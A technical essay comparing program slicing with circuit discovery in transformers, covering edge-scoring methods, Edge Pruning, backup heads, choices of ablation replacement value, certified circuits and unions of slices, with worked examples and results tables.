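Scoring edges by gradient can therefore go wrong in two ways. The gradient may misestimate the effect of removing one edge, and the effects of removing edges separately may not predict the effect of removing them together. Better estimates help only with the first problem. Critical slicing uses no estimates, but it can still produce a program that divides by zero, because it tests each deletion separately.

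Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe three ways in which edges into the same component can combine. They built a tiny transformer for each, with two heads, A and B, and zero as the replacement value:

| Arrangement | Full output | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adder: output is A + B | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
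| AND: both inputs needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR: either input is enough | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The separate losses sum to the joint loss only for the adder. For AND, their sum is larger than the joint loss, but the chosen circuit still keeps both edges because both score highly. For OR, both edges score 0, so a method that discards low-scoring edges removes both, just as critical slicing deletes both assignments.

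In Chen and colleagues' test on the OR network, EAP found neither edge, while ACDC found one. In the OR network that Conmy and colleagues built, a method that scored components separately also found neither input.

EAP-IG should do better here, although Chen and colleagues did not test it. Blending the prompts changes both inputs at once, so their total goes from 0 to 2 and passes through the range where it affects the output. Each edge's score is −0.4 with five steps and approaches −0.5 with many, so the sum of the two scores approaches the joint loss. Exact ablation gives both edges a score of 0, so EAP-IG's scores are more useful for this arrangement, even though it is supposedly the cruder method.

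### Backup heads

Trained networks also contain arrangements like this. Wang and colleagues ablated the three heads that copy the right name to the output in the Mary and John task. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

Wang and colleagues found these backup heads by repeating their search with the three main heads ablated, and added the eight most influential ones to their circuit. Before the ablation, four of the eight already behaved much like the main heads. The others behaved differently, for example by attending equally to both names. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network at each step, so the network learns to work without any one of them.

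The earlier measurements replaced a head's output only along its direct route to the final scores, so they did not reveal the backup heads. Later heads still received the normal output and had nothing to compensate for. An ordinary ablation also changes what later heads receive, but if they compensate, a main head can look unimportant.

A faithfulness score does not show whether a circuit is missing the backup heads. Wang and colleagues tried a simpler circuit that left out the backups, the two heads that work against the right answer, and a few others. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the network's 3.56, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away.

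Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a further criterion, completeness: the circuit and the network should still perform alike after any given set of heads is removed from both. The simpler circuit fails when the three main heads are removed, because it lacks the network's backup heads. The 26-head circuit passed with random sets and with whole groups of similar heads. But a search for the most damaging sets found some whose removal left the circuit's and the network's performance as much as 3.09 apart.

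Slicing has no such requirement. The original program works without `a = 1`, but after ORBS deletes `b = 1`, the program needs that line. The result is still a correct slice, because the definition covers what the slice does on the chosen inputs, not how it would respond to further deletions.

### Training a mask over all the edges

Bhaskar and colleagues proposed Edge Pruning, which chooses all the edges together. It gives every edge a mask value z between 0 and 1, and feeds the component at the end of the edge a mixture:

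value passed on = z × e + (1 − z) × e′

An edge with mask z = 1 works normally, and one with z = 0 is fully ablated. In the EAP example, where the normal value is 2.0 and the ablated value is 0.5, a mask of 0.8 passes on 1.7. Because masks can change gradually, Edge Pruning can use gradients to adjust all of them at each step. A slicer can't delete 20% of a line, so it has to try deletions one by one or in groups.

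The network's own weights stay fixed. Training changes only the masks, to reduce

KL divergence from the full network + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

where s is the share of edges removed so far and t is a target that rises during training. Training also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to keep up the pressure towards the target. A second set of masks can switch off all of a component's outgoing edges at once, which Bhaskar and colleagues needed to reach very small circuits. At the end, every mask above a threshold becomes 1 and the rest become 0.

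Training draws each mask's value at random from a distribution that favours the two extremes, and adjusts that distribution as it goes. This helps with redundant edges. Suppose either of two edges is enough. Training could keep each edge half the time or keep one all the time. Both options use one edge on average, but the first drops both edges in a quarter of the draws, and the output then fails. Training therefore tends to settle on one edge, so rounding the masks afterwards does little harm.

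### How Edge Pruning compares

Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning, ACDC and EAP on GPT-2 small. On a version of the Mary and John task with a single sentence template, and on choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, Edge Pruning was only slightly better, and only for the smallest circuits. The gap was larger on Greater-Than and on a version of the Mary and John task with 30 templates. For the latter, these are the results for circuits that keep about 3.4% of the edges:

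| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

More examples didn't help EAP, so its poor result isn't due to a small sample. Bhaskar and colleagues did not include EAP-IG or exact single-edge scores, so we can't tell how much of EAP's error comes from bad gradient estimates and how much from ignoring interactions. Edge Pruning's running time hardly grows with the number of examples because it always takes 3,000 training steps.

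The paper's best-known figure is that Edge Pruning needed 2.65 times fewer edges than ACDC on this task. Its circuit with 1.2% of the edges was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 3.2%, and did the task equally well. Matching ACDC is a weak test here, because ACDC's circuits of roughly this size had a KL divergence of 0.92, worse than the 0.69 or so that Bhaskar and colleagues note would result from choosing at random between the two names. Edge Pruning's KL divergence of 0.25 at equal size is more impressive.

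"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" also applies edge pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million edges. The model evaluated expressions such as "(True and False) or True", given either an instruction or three worked examples.

| | Edges | Accuracy | Same answer as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, instruction | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | – |
| Circuit, instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 90.00% |
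| Full model, worked examples | 3,872,820 | 89.25% | – |
| Circuit, worked examples | 1,464 | 87.25% | 91.25% |

Keeping this much accuracy with under 0.04% of the edges is striking for a model of this size. But slicing requires the same output as the original, and by that standard the circuits match the model less closely than their accuracy suggests. The instruction circuit loses under three points of accuracy but gives a different answer from the full model on one prompt in ten.

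The two circuits share 653 edges, about 1,700 times as many as expected by chance. A circuit with only those edges reaches 72.5% accuracy with the instruction and 68.25% with worked examples, so the model probably uses much of the same computation in both settings. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 graphics processors. Bhaskar and colleagues could interpret only a small part of the result.

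### Does joint optimisation solve the redundancy problem?

Optimising all edges at once only partly solves the problem of interchangeable edges. Edge Pruning normally keeps at least one of two such edges, because discarding both would change the output and raise the KL term in its loss. But once one is in the circuit, the other adds nothing to faithfulness and reduces sparsity, so training removes it. In Chen and colleagues' OR network, Edge Pruning kept one edge, as ACDC did, and which one it kept depended on the initial mask values.

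A slicer that follows a dependence graph would keep both `a = 1` and `b = 1`, since both values flow into the sum, without checking whether one would be enough. Methods that search for a small sufficient set of parts will drop one of the two, in both programs and networks.

Bhaskar and colleagues saw signs of such arbitrary choices when they repeated Edge Pruning from 12 random starting points. The circuits were almost identical in size and faithfulness, but two circuits typically shared only 50% to 70% of the edges that appeared in either one. At 60%, two circuits of 1,000 edges each would have 750 in common. The researchers suggest that the varying edges may be redundant. Some edges also mattered more in the circuit than in the full model, which would be expected if the circuit had lost their backups. The researchers therefore advise checking any finding from a circuit on the full model.

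To find both edges of an OR arrangement, Chen and colleagues add a test that runs in the opposite direction. It starts with every edge ablated and restores one at a time. In the OR network, restoring either edge brings back the output, so the test finds both. In the AND network, restoring one edge does nothing, so it finds neither. Combining the results sorts the edges:

| Ablating the edge matters | Restoring the edge matters | Arrangement |
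|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AND |
| No | Yes | OR |
| Yes | Yes | Adder |

*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a paper on what happens to circuits when developers train a language model further, sorts edges in the same way. The method needs two circuits of similar size. Otherwise, many adder edges appear in only one of them, and the method puts those edges in the wrong group.

The sorting of edges makes sense in the Mary and John task, where the OR edges into a component nearly always come from heads that do the same job, while the AND edges come from heads with different jobs. Removing the combined circuits from GPT-2 small also did more damage than removing ordinary circuits of the same size, which is expected if the combined circuits contain more of the backup routes.

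The combined circuits also varied less between runs. For circuits of 1,000 edges, the average number of differences between two runs fell by about 90 for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the recovered OR edges. For Edge Pruning, however, they trained two masks separately and averaged them, which reduces random variation by itself and could explain part of the drop.

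A combined circuit includes the backup routes, so at a given size it has less room for other edges. For ACDC and Edge Pruning, it was no more faithful than an ordinary circuit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the benefit hard to demonstrate. The backups are unnecessary if the goal is the smallest circuit that works, but anyone planning to disable a behaviour by removing its circuit needs to know about them.

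### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares discovery methods on the same tasks. It covers the Mary and John task, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question, on models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. For each method, it measures the faithfulness of circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and calculates two areas. The area under the faithfulness curve is larger when the circuits do the task well. The area between the curve and 1 should be small, and it grows when the circuits do either worse or better than the full model.

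Mueller and colleagues found that the best-performing methods were attribution methods, such as EAP and EAP-IG, and methods that train masks. But both areas give little weight to the small circuits that people can hope to read, because circuits with under 1% of the edges cover only 1% of the horizontal axis. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 0 up to that size and 1 from 2% onwards would have an area of only about 0.015 between its curve and the ideal. Neither measure penalises a circuit for leaving out one of two redundant routes.

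Later work on the benchmark has mostly improved edge scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked particularly well in an open competition, as did filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradients in EAP and EAP-IG with RelP, which uses different rules for passing credit backwards through the network. It finds that RelP works well for edges between heads and MLP layers.

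Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a software library with 13 discovery methods. They compared six of them on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, scoring whole heads and MLP layers instead of edges:

| Method | Faithfulness, values from another prompt | Faithfulness, zeros | Share of 15 known heads found | Time |
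|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% | 66 s |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% | 87 s |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% | 140 s |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% | 3,322 s |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% | 63 s |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% | 25 s |

EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that chooses its blends adaptively. IBCircuit trains a mask like Edge Pruning, but over components rather than edges. CD-T splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts and tracks both through the network.

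CD-T's circuit is faithful by both measures, but its 15 top-ranked components include none of the heads that Wang and colleagues identified. Twelve of the 15 are MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left intact and so couldn't have listed. Low overlap with a known circuit therefore doesn't mean that a circuit is wrong.

ACDC's poor result is weak evidence about how well its search works. The number of edges ACDC keeps is not fixed in advance, so Seth and colleagues had to convert those edges into a fixed number of components, and they think this conversion probably caused the low scores. They ran each method with one random seed and do not present the table as a general ranking.

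## What takes the place of a deleted part

Someone could object that slicing and circuit discovery remove parts in different senses. Slicing deletes a statement without replacing it, but a researcher who ablates an attention head has to substitute a value for its output. A slice would then depend only on the program and the criterion, while a circuit would also depend on the values the researcher chose.

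Deleting an assignment from a program removes an instruction but leaves the variable in place. A later statement that reads the variable gets whatever memory already holds at that address.

### Leftover values in memory

This affects ORBS, which deletes lines and reruns the program. Binkley and Moonen (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Execution Environment on Observation-Based Slicing*, point out that ORBS deletes the line `a = 0` if the memory for `a` happens to contain zero already. Another of their examples, slightly condensed and with the functions renamed, is:

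```
1  int first()  { int a;
2                 a = 42;
3                 return a; }
4  int second() { int b;
5                 b = 42;
6                 return b; }
7  main()       { int x, y;
8                 x = first();
9                 y = second(); }
```

Suppose the criterion is the final value of `y`. A slicer that follows dependences keeps line 5, because `y` gets its value from there. But on many systems, a function stores its local variables in memory that the previous call has just finished using. `b` then occupies the memory that held `a`, which still contains 42, so `y` is correct even without line 5. A slicer that tests this deletion while line 8 is still present will accept it. It then has to keep the call to `first`, even though `y` doesn't depend on that call in the source code.

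To find out how often this happens, Binkley and Moonen computed slices for 2,921 criteria in 69 C programs. They used three execution environments: code compiled with gcc, code compiled with clang, and code compiled with clang to WebAssembly, a portable format that they ran in a virtual machine. They tried seven combinations (each environment alone, each pair, and all three) and accepted a deletion only if the output was right in every environment in the combination.

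They then compared the seven slices for each criterion in pairs, and 77% of the pairs were identical. Some slices behaved differently from run to run, and others had lost the criterion, typically because the tests were inadequate. Without these, 1,781 criteria remained, and 66% of the pairs were identical, so the environment changed the slice in about a third of the comparisons, though some differences were very minor. Slices made with gcc alone differed from those checked in all three environments for 45% of the criteria, usually because ORBS had deleted lines that it had to keep in another environment.

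The word counter was one of the 69 programs. Binkley and Moonen sliced it for the variable that records whether the current character belongs to a word. With clang, ORBS kept the line that first sets this variable to zero. With gcc or WebAssembly, it deleted the line because the memory already contained zero. In a slice for the word count, ORBS deleted `words = 0` for the same reason. With clang, it then had to keep the unused declaration `int lines`, because deleting that would have moved `words` to an address that didn't contain zero.

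These leftovers resemble the replacement values in circuit discovery. A value left behind by an earlier function call is like a head's output on another prompt. The WebAssembly virtual machine probably fills its memory with zeros at the start, which is like zero ablation. ORBS keeps `b = 42` there because `y` would otherwise be 0.

Slicers that follow a dependence graph avoid the problem by keeping every assignment whose value a remaining statement might read, so nothing in the slice reads a deleted value. In the word counter, for example, replacing `words = words + 1` with `words = 7` would leave the slice for the line count correct. In a transformer, however, later components read the output of nearly every removed part, so the replacement value nearly always matters.

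### Zero, an average, or a value from another prompt

Suppose a small network chooses between three words, "Mary", "John" and "the". Component n outputs 5 whenever a name should come next, which raises the scores of both names. Component m outputs 1.5 if the right name is Mary and −1.5 if it is John, and the network adds m to Mary's score and subtracts it from John's. The score for "the" is always 3. Every test prompt calls for a name, and the right name is Mary in half of them. On a prompt where it is Mary, ablating one component at a time gives these scores:

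| Replacement | Mary | John | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| n set to zero | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 |
| n set to its mean, 5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| m set to its mean, 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| m taken from a John prompt, −1.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3 |

Setting a component's output to zero tests whether the network works without that output. Without n, it fails, because "the" then gets the highest score. The logit difference between the names is still 3, so detecting this failure requires a metric that covers other words. Zero may also be an unusual value for the component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state. Wang and colleagues suspected that later components rely on a head's usual output. If so, zero will disrupt them even if the head carries no information about the prompt. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026),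 which adapts Llama models to low-resource languages, reports that zero ablation is harsher than mean ablation and gives more variable faithfulness.

Replacing a component's output with its mean tests whether the output's variation across the chosen prompts matters. Since n doesn't vary, replacing it with its mean changes nothing, so n looks irrelevant. That's acceptable if the researcher is asking how the network chooses between two names, but not if they're asking how it produces a name at all.

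The choice of prompts to average over therefore matters as much as the decision to use an average. If n is 5 on one text in ten and 0 on the rest, its mean over general text is 0.5. Replacing n with this mean would reduce Mary's score to 2, below that of "the", and n would look important again. Gao and colleagues average over general training text for their sparse models.

An average can also be a value that the component never produces. Suppose a component outputs 10 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the others, and a later component reacts to anything above 0.5. Replacing the output with its mean, 1, would make the later component react on every prompt, which is wrong nine times out of ten. Replacing it with 0 would be wrong only one time in ten.

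Replacing a component's value with one from another prompt tests whether it matters which prompt the value came from. The component does produce such values, but they carry information about the other prompt. Replacing m with its value from a John prompt changes the logit difference from 3 to −3, while replacing it with the mean changes the difference to 0. The effect looks twice as large, although both replacements remove the same information about the original prompt. If the other prompt also calls for a name, n again looks irrelevant.

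Gao and colleagues considered a stricter test, in which removed parts take values from across the training text instead of one average. In early results, this test was much harder for their circuits to pass. They kept using the average and report that it gives much more complete circuits than values from paired prompts do.

### When the average already gives the answer

In one case, mean replacement produced empty circuits. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer that does symbolic regression, meaning that it reads numerical data and writes a formula to fit it. They looked for the components that make it write a particular operation, such as a sine, and computed the replacement averages from 1,000 equations the model had seen in training.

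This worked well for sine. When every component in the model's encoder (the part that reads the data) was replaced by its average, sine was never among the model's top three choices, and a circuit of 57 components restored it every time. For addition and multiplication, the search returned empty circuits, which pass the test because these operations are so common in the data that the model defaults to them even when fully ablated.

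An empty circuit means that the average values are enough to make the model write a plus sign, not that no component is needed for addition. The usual faithfulness formula would not help, because it divides by the difference between the full network and the empty one, which is close to zero here.

Van Breda and Acar switched to values from copies of each equation that had other operations in place of the original. Addition was then the model's first choice in 16% of cases, down from 93%, but it was still among the top three in 99%. For other operations, they still recommend the mean, which gave smaller circuits and met their criteria more often. Anyone using either kind of value should first check that the fully ablated network no longer does the task.

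### How much faithfulness scores change

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how far such choices affect the Mary and John circuit. The original faithfulness of 87% came from replacing heads with averages at particular token positions. Miller and colleagues changed the procedure in several ways:

- Values from individual prompts gave lower scores than averages.
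- Averages over more prompts gave higher scores.
- Ablating heads at every token position gave lower scores.
- Ablating separate edges instead of whole heads gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% at the original token positions.

Some combinations gave scores below zero. The 87% therefore depends on the testing method as well as the circuit. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

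The replacement value explains only part of this variation. The choice between edges and whole components also matters, though it doesn't always change scores in the same direction. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that, on a copying task, keeping all the outgoing edges of a circuit's components instead of only the selected ones raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

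Miller and colleagues also found a real case of a component that carries constant information. In the compiled network that calculates the fraction of letters that are x, one edge gives an attention head the position of each letter. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing the edge's value with one from another input changes nothing, while replacing it with zero removes the information. Conmy and colleagues had included this edge in the reference circuit, which is correct when the replacement is zero. Their search methods left the edge out when they used values from other inputs, and so appeared to make a mistake. Miller and colleagues corrected the reference circuit to match the replacement values, and all three methods they tested then scored perfectly.

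They conclude that prompts alone don't determine which circuit is best. In slicing terms, the replacement rule has to be part of the criterion.

Later results show that the effect of the replacement value depends on the experiment. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples in its prompt to give sums that are one too high. When the relevant heads were ablated, the model always gave the ordinary sum, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value specific to each prompt. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup heads in GPT-2 small. A ranking based on ablating one head at a time placed a true backup above another head about 60% of the time with zero and 75% with the mean, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's own method, which takes other ablations into account, scored between 94% and 97% with all four kinds of replacement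 value it tested.

### The least harmful constant

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) explains why different replacement values give different results by separating two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information the network needs. Spoofing gives later components false information, so they treat the prompt like a different one or receive a combination of values that never occurred in training. In the toy network, setting m to its mean only deletes information, while using a value from a John prompt also spoofs.

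Only deletion reflects how much the network needs the component. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson use the constant a that gives the lowest value of

average over prompts of L(output with the component set to a, normal output)

where L measures the difference between two outputs. Zero and the mean are constants too, so they can't do better. Neither can a value drawn at random without regard to the prompt. Since none of these carries any information about the prompt, any loss beyond that of the best constant comes from spoofing.

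This extra loss is large. For the median head or MLP layer on the Mary and John task, the loss with the best constant was 11% of the loss with zero, 18% of the loss with a value from a random prompt, and 33% of the loss with the mean. So even with the mean, about two-thirds of a typical component's apparent importance came from the replacement value.

Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), which replaces pruned units with constants, approximates the loss by a quadratic and gets a formula:

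c = (h₁A₁ + ... + hₙAₙ − g₁ − ... − gₙ) / (h₁ + ... + hₙ)

Here Aₛ is the unit's output on input s, and gₛ and hₛ are the slope and curvature of the loss at that output. Inputs where the loss has higher curvature get more weight. For example, if the outputs on two inputs are 1 and 3, the curvatures are 3 and 1, and the slopes cancel out, the constant is 1.5 instead of the plain mean of 2.

The best constant wouldn't solve the problem of empty circuits for addition, because by definition it reproduces the network's normal output at least as well as the mean does. If the mean already makes the model write a plus sign, the best constant will too.

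### Copying values between two runs of a program

Software engineers had used values from another run long before researchers began looking for circuits in language models. Zeller (2002), in *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, did so to explain why a version of the GCC compiler crashed on a short C program. Without the characters `+ 1.0`, the same program compiled normally, which gave Zeller a failing run and a passing run to compare:

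1. Pause both runs at the same point and list every difference between their variables and data structures.
2. Copy some of the differing values from the failing run into the passing one, and let it continue.
3. If it crashes in the same way as the failing run, look for the cause among the copied values. If it finishes normally, set those values aside. If anything else happens, try another group.
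4. Repeat until only one difference is left.

Halfway through the compilation, there were 871 differences. Copying 436 of them made GCC abort with an error about its inconsistent state, and so did copying the other half. Copying smaller groups worked better, and after 44 tests the search had narrowed the differences to one, an extra node for an addition in the compiler's internal representation of the program. At a point just before the crash, 15 tests reduced 1,224 differences to one pointer. It created a loop in a structure that should have been a tree, and the compiler followed the loop until it crashed.

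Like Zeller's method, ACDC copies internal values between runs on two similar inputs, but it lacks one of his safeguards. If a mixture of values led to behaviour that neither original run had shown, Zeller treated the test as unresolved. A network returns scores for any mixture of values and never aborts, so a fall in the logit difference can mean either that a head carried needed information or that the mixed values conflict. A comparable safeguard would be to set aside every test in which the network's top choice isn't a name from either prompt.

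Zeller also noted that the method can identify a variable as a cause only if its value differs between the two runs. For the same reason, using a value from another prompt fails to reveal n in the toy network. Where the method does apply, it can be more precise than slicing, because it can rule out a variable that a dependence graph links to the failure but that doesn't affect it in this run. Cleve and Zeller's follow-up, *Locating Causes of Program Failures*, used such comparisons to find when new variables become causes of the failure during a run.

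### Certifying a circuit for a range of values

A researcher can require a circuit to work with many replacement values instead of defending the choice of one. A slice that follows a dependence graph works with any values in place of the deleted ones, because no remaining statement reads them. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan define a weaker version of this property for networks.

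They start from a few images and let every pixel vary slightly. As the pixels vary, so do the outputs of the components outside the circuit, and these outputs make up the range of replacement values. A circuit is patching-robust if, for every chosen image x and every set of values α in the range,

|circuit's output on x, with the removed parts set to α − network's output on x| ≤ δ

where δ is the tolerance. For image classifiers, the output compared is the logit of the correct class.

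The range contains infinitely many values, so sampling cannot prove that a circuit is robust. Hadad and colleagues instead join two copies of the network. One copy processes the varying image and supplies the values for the removed parts, and the other runs the circuit on x. A verifier, which is software that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's output, then checks whether the difference can exceed δ. The search works backwards through the network as ACDC does, but removes a part only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit stays within the tolerance.

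Hadad and colleagues compared this with searches that use zero or the mean, and tested all the resulting circuits over the same range:

| Images | Parts in the network | Robust: zero | Robust: mean | Robust: certified | Parts kept: zero, mean, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 58.0% | 55.7% | 100% | 20.0, 19.2, 17.0 | 715 s |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 46.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 65.1, 64.1, 65.6 | 5,409 s |
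| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 38.0% | 40.5% | 100% | 32.6, 33.4, 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 57.1% | 63.3% | 100% | 5.8, 5.4, 5.4 | 176 s |

The searches that used zero or the mean took 0.3 seconds or less on average. Between 33% and 63% of their circuits were robust, while all of the certified circuits were, since the certified search rejects any removal that it can't certify. More surprisingly, certification didn't require larger circuits, and on the digits the certified circuits were smaller on average. But none of the methods removed much from the CIFAR-10 network, where the certified circuits kept 91% of the filters.

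The guarantee covers only values that the removed parts could take on images very similar to the chosen ones, so a certified circuit could still fail if those parts were set to zero or to values from a very different image. The guarantee also depends heavily on how wide this range of values is. For a single image with no variation allowed, every removed part would keep its normal value, and even an empty circuit would pass.

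Hadad and colleagues also use the method to certify circuits over ranges of inputs, but for now it is limited to small networks. The digit classifier has about 10,500 parameters, compared with 124 million in GPT-2 small, and the CIFAR-10 network took an hour and a half per circuit. Hadad and colleagues say current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models, but they expect the method to work on larger models as verifiers improve.

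## Why a circuit depends on the inputs used to find it

A slice only has to be correct on the inputs in its criterion. Researchers also find a circuit using particular inputs, called its discovery set, but they usually describe it as the circuit for a task, such as addition. The task covers many more prompts than the discovery set, so the description is accurate only if the circuit also works on the rest.

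### Between one input and every input

Conditioned slicing lies between static and dynamic slicing. In Canfora, Cimitile and De Lucia's version (*Conditioned Program Slicing*, 1998), the programmer writes a logical formula about the input variables, and the slice must be correct on every input that satisfies the formula.

Tip's short program counts up to n, setting `x` to 17 at each even number and 18 at each odd one. The dynamic slice for n = 2 omits the assignment of 18 and only has to be correct for that input. A conditioned slice for "n is even and greater than zero" can omit the same line, but it has to be correct for every positive even n. A static slice is a conditioned slice whose condition is always true, and a dynamic slice is one whose condition specifies a single input, such as "n = 2".

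| | Where it has to be correct | How the inputs are specified |
|---|---|---|
| Static slice | On every input | No specification needed |
| Conditioned slice | On every input that meets a condition | A formula |
| Dynamic slice | On the given inputs | A list of inputs |
| Circuit | Approximately, on average over test prompts | Example prompts and the name of a task |

A circuit is closest to a dynamic slice for a set of inputs. Discovery methods run the network only on the listed prompts and keep the parts that matter on those prompts, much as ORBS does with its test inputs. Circuit researchers usually also test the circuit on held-out prompts from the same source, which dynamic slicing doesn't require. A good result is a reason to expect similar results on more prompts of that kind, though not a guarantee, and it is little evidence about prompts of a different kind.

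To treat a circuit as a conditioned slice, we would have to write the task down as a condition, and nobody has done so. Rai and colleagues point out that a task in circuit research is a human concept with no formal specification, which researchers represent by a dataset. Their addition prompts look like "10 + 50 =", with every number a single token, and one could state this format as a condition. But "addition" also covers "What is ten plus fifty?" and sums of five numbers, and no formula determines which of these the circuit should handle. Even for the narrow format, running a sample of prompts doesn't establish anything about all of them.

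### Slices for separate inputs may not combine

Suppose a programmer has a dynamic slice for each of several inputs and wants one slice that works for all of them. The obvious approach is to take the union, keeping every line that appears in any of the slices. This can fail, as De Lucia, Harman and colleagues showed in *Unions of Slices are not Slices* (2003) with this program:

```
1  read n
2  x = 1
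3  y = 2
4  if n is 1:
5      y = 1
6  if y is 2:
7      x = 2
```

The criterion is the final value of `x`:

| | `x` when n = 1 | `x` when n = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 1 | 2 |
| Slice for n = 1 (line 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Slice for n = 2 (lines 3, 6, 7) | 2 | 2 |
| Union (lines 2, 3, 6, 7) | 2 | 2 |

When n is 1, line 5 changes `y`, which prevents line 7 from running. The slice for n = 1 therefore omits line 7, and so it omits line 5 too. When n is 2, line 5 never runs, so the slice contains line 7 but not line 5. The union of the two slices therefore includes line 7 but not the lines that prevent it from running when n is 1. A slice that is correct for both inputs must contain all seven lines.

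Hall had already found in 1995 that unions of dynamic slices can fail, and proposed simultaneous dynamic slicing instead. This method is meant to extract a smaller working program from a large system, given representative inputs for the behaviours the developer wants to keep. Hall's algorithm builds one slice step by step, taking all the inputs into account, and in experiments it consistently gave much smaller programs than three competing approaches. ORBS also avoids the problem, because it accepts a deletion only if the shortened program gives the right values on every input.

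Unions of static slices can also compute wrong values, though for a different reason. For example, a program might set `x = 2`, add 1 to `x` and copy it to `y`, then set `x = 2` again, add 1 and copy it to `z`. By Weiser's definition, a slice for `z` may keep the first `x = 2` in place of the second, since the two lines are identical. The union of this slice and the slice for `y` adds 1 twice before setting `z`, so `z` ends up as 4 instead of 3. Slicers that follow dependences keep the second `x = 2`, so their unions are correct. Following dependences isn't enough to make unions of dynamic slices correct, as the seven-line program shows.

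De Lucia and colleagues expected unions of conditioned slices to have the same problem, and thought it safer to join the conditions with "or" and compute one slice for the combined condition. *Building executable union slices using conditioned slicing* (Danicic, De Lucia and Harman, 2004) later connected the two techniques.

A union of dynamic slices can still help someone who only wants to read the code. In *Union Slices for Program Maintenance* (2002), Beszédes, Faragó and colleagues computed such unions for three C programs of 1,595 to 5,400 executable lines, running each program 14 to 49 times. The average union slice contained 15% of the program, compared with 72% for the average static slice. The union slices grew much more slowly after the first 3 to 15 runs.

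Beszédes and colleagues define the realizable slice as the union of slices over all possible runs. Nobody can usually compute it, but it must contain the union slice and lie inside the static one. The slow growth of the union slice is only weak evidence that it is close to the realizable slice, because the test runs together executed only 59% of the lines on average, and a union slice can't include a line that never ran. Szegedi, Gergely and colleagues found in *Verifying the Concept of Union Slices on Java Programs* that union slices typically stopped growing once new tests no longer reached new code. A circuit that stops changing as researchers add prompts may likewise have stabilised only because the new prompts resemble the old ones.

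### Averaging scores and joining circuits

Methods that score edges, such as EAP, usually average each edge's scores over the discovery set instead of taking a union. A union would keep every part that matters for at least one input, but averaging can lose some of them. If an edge scores 1.0 on 5% of the prompts and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.05, so it ranks below an edge that scores 0.1 on every prompt. Rai and colleagues warn that averaging may recover only part of a mechanism that the model uses on few of the prompts.

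Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried joining finished circuits. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters to carry out ten operations on strings of symbols and found a circuit of neurons for each operation. Given the string A B C, "repeat" produces A B C A B C, "reverse" produces C B A, and "echo" produces A B C C. They then joined the circuits for repeat and reverse by keeping every neuron that was in either one:

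| Circuit | Accuracy on repeat | Accuracy on reverse | Accuracy on echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 86% | 12% | 6% |
| Reverse | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Union | 69% | 10% | 78% |

The union almost completely lost the ability to reverse a string. The replacement values may be partly responsible, because neurons outside the union took their average values on repeat prompts, whereas the reverse circuit had used averages from reverse prompts. (Joining the same circuits in the opposite order would therefore give a different result.)

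The drop on repeat, from 86% to 69%, must come from interference by the extra neurons from the reverse circuit. The union contains the whole repeat circuit and uses the same averages for neurons outside the union, so replacement values can't explain the drop. The only change is that the extra neurons now carry their normal values. Adding line 7 to a correct slice for n = 1 causes a similar problem in the seven-line program.

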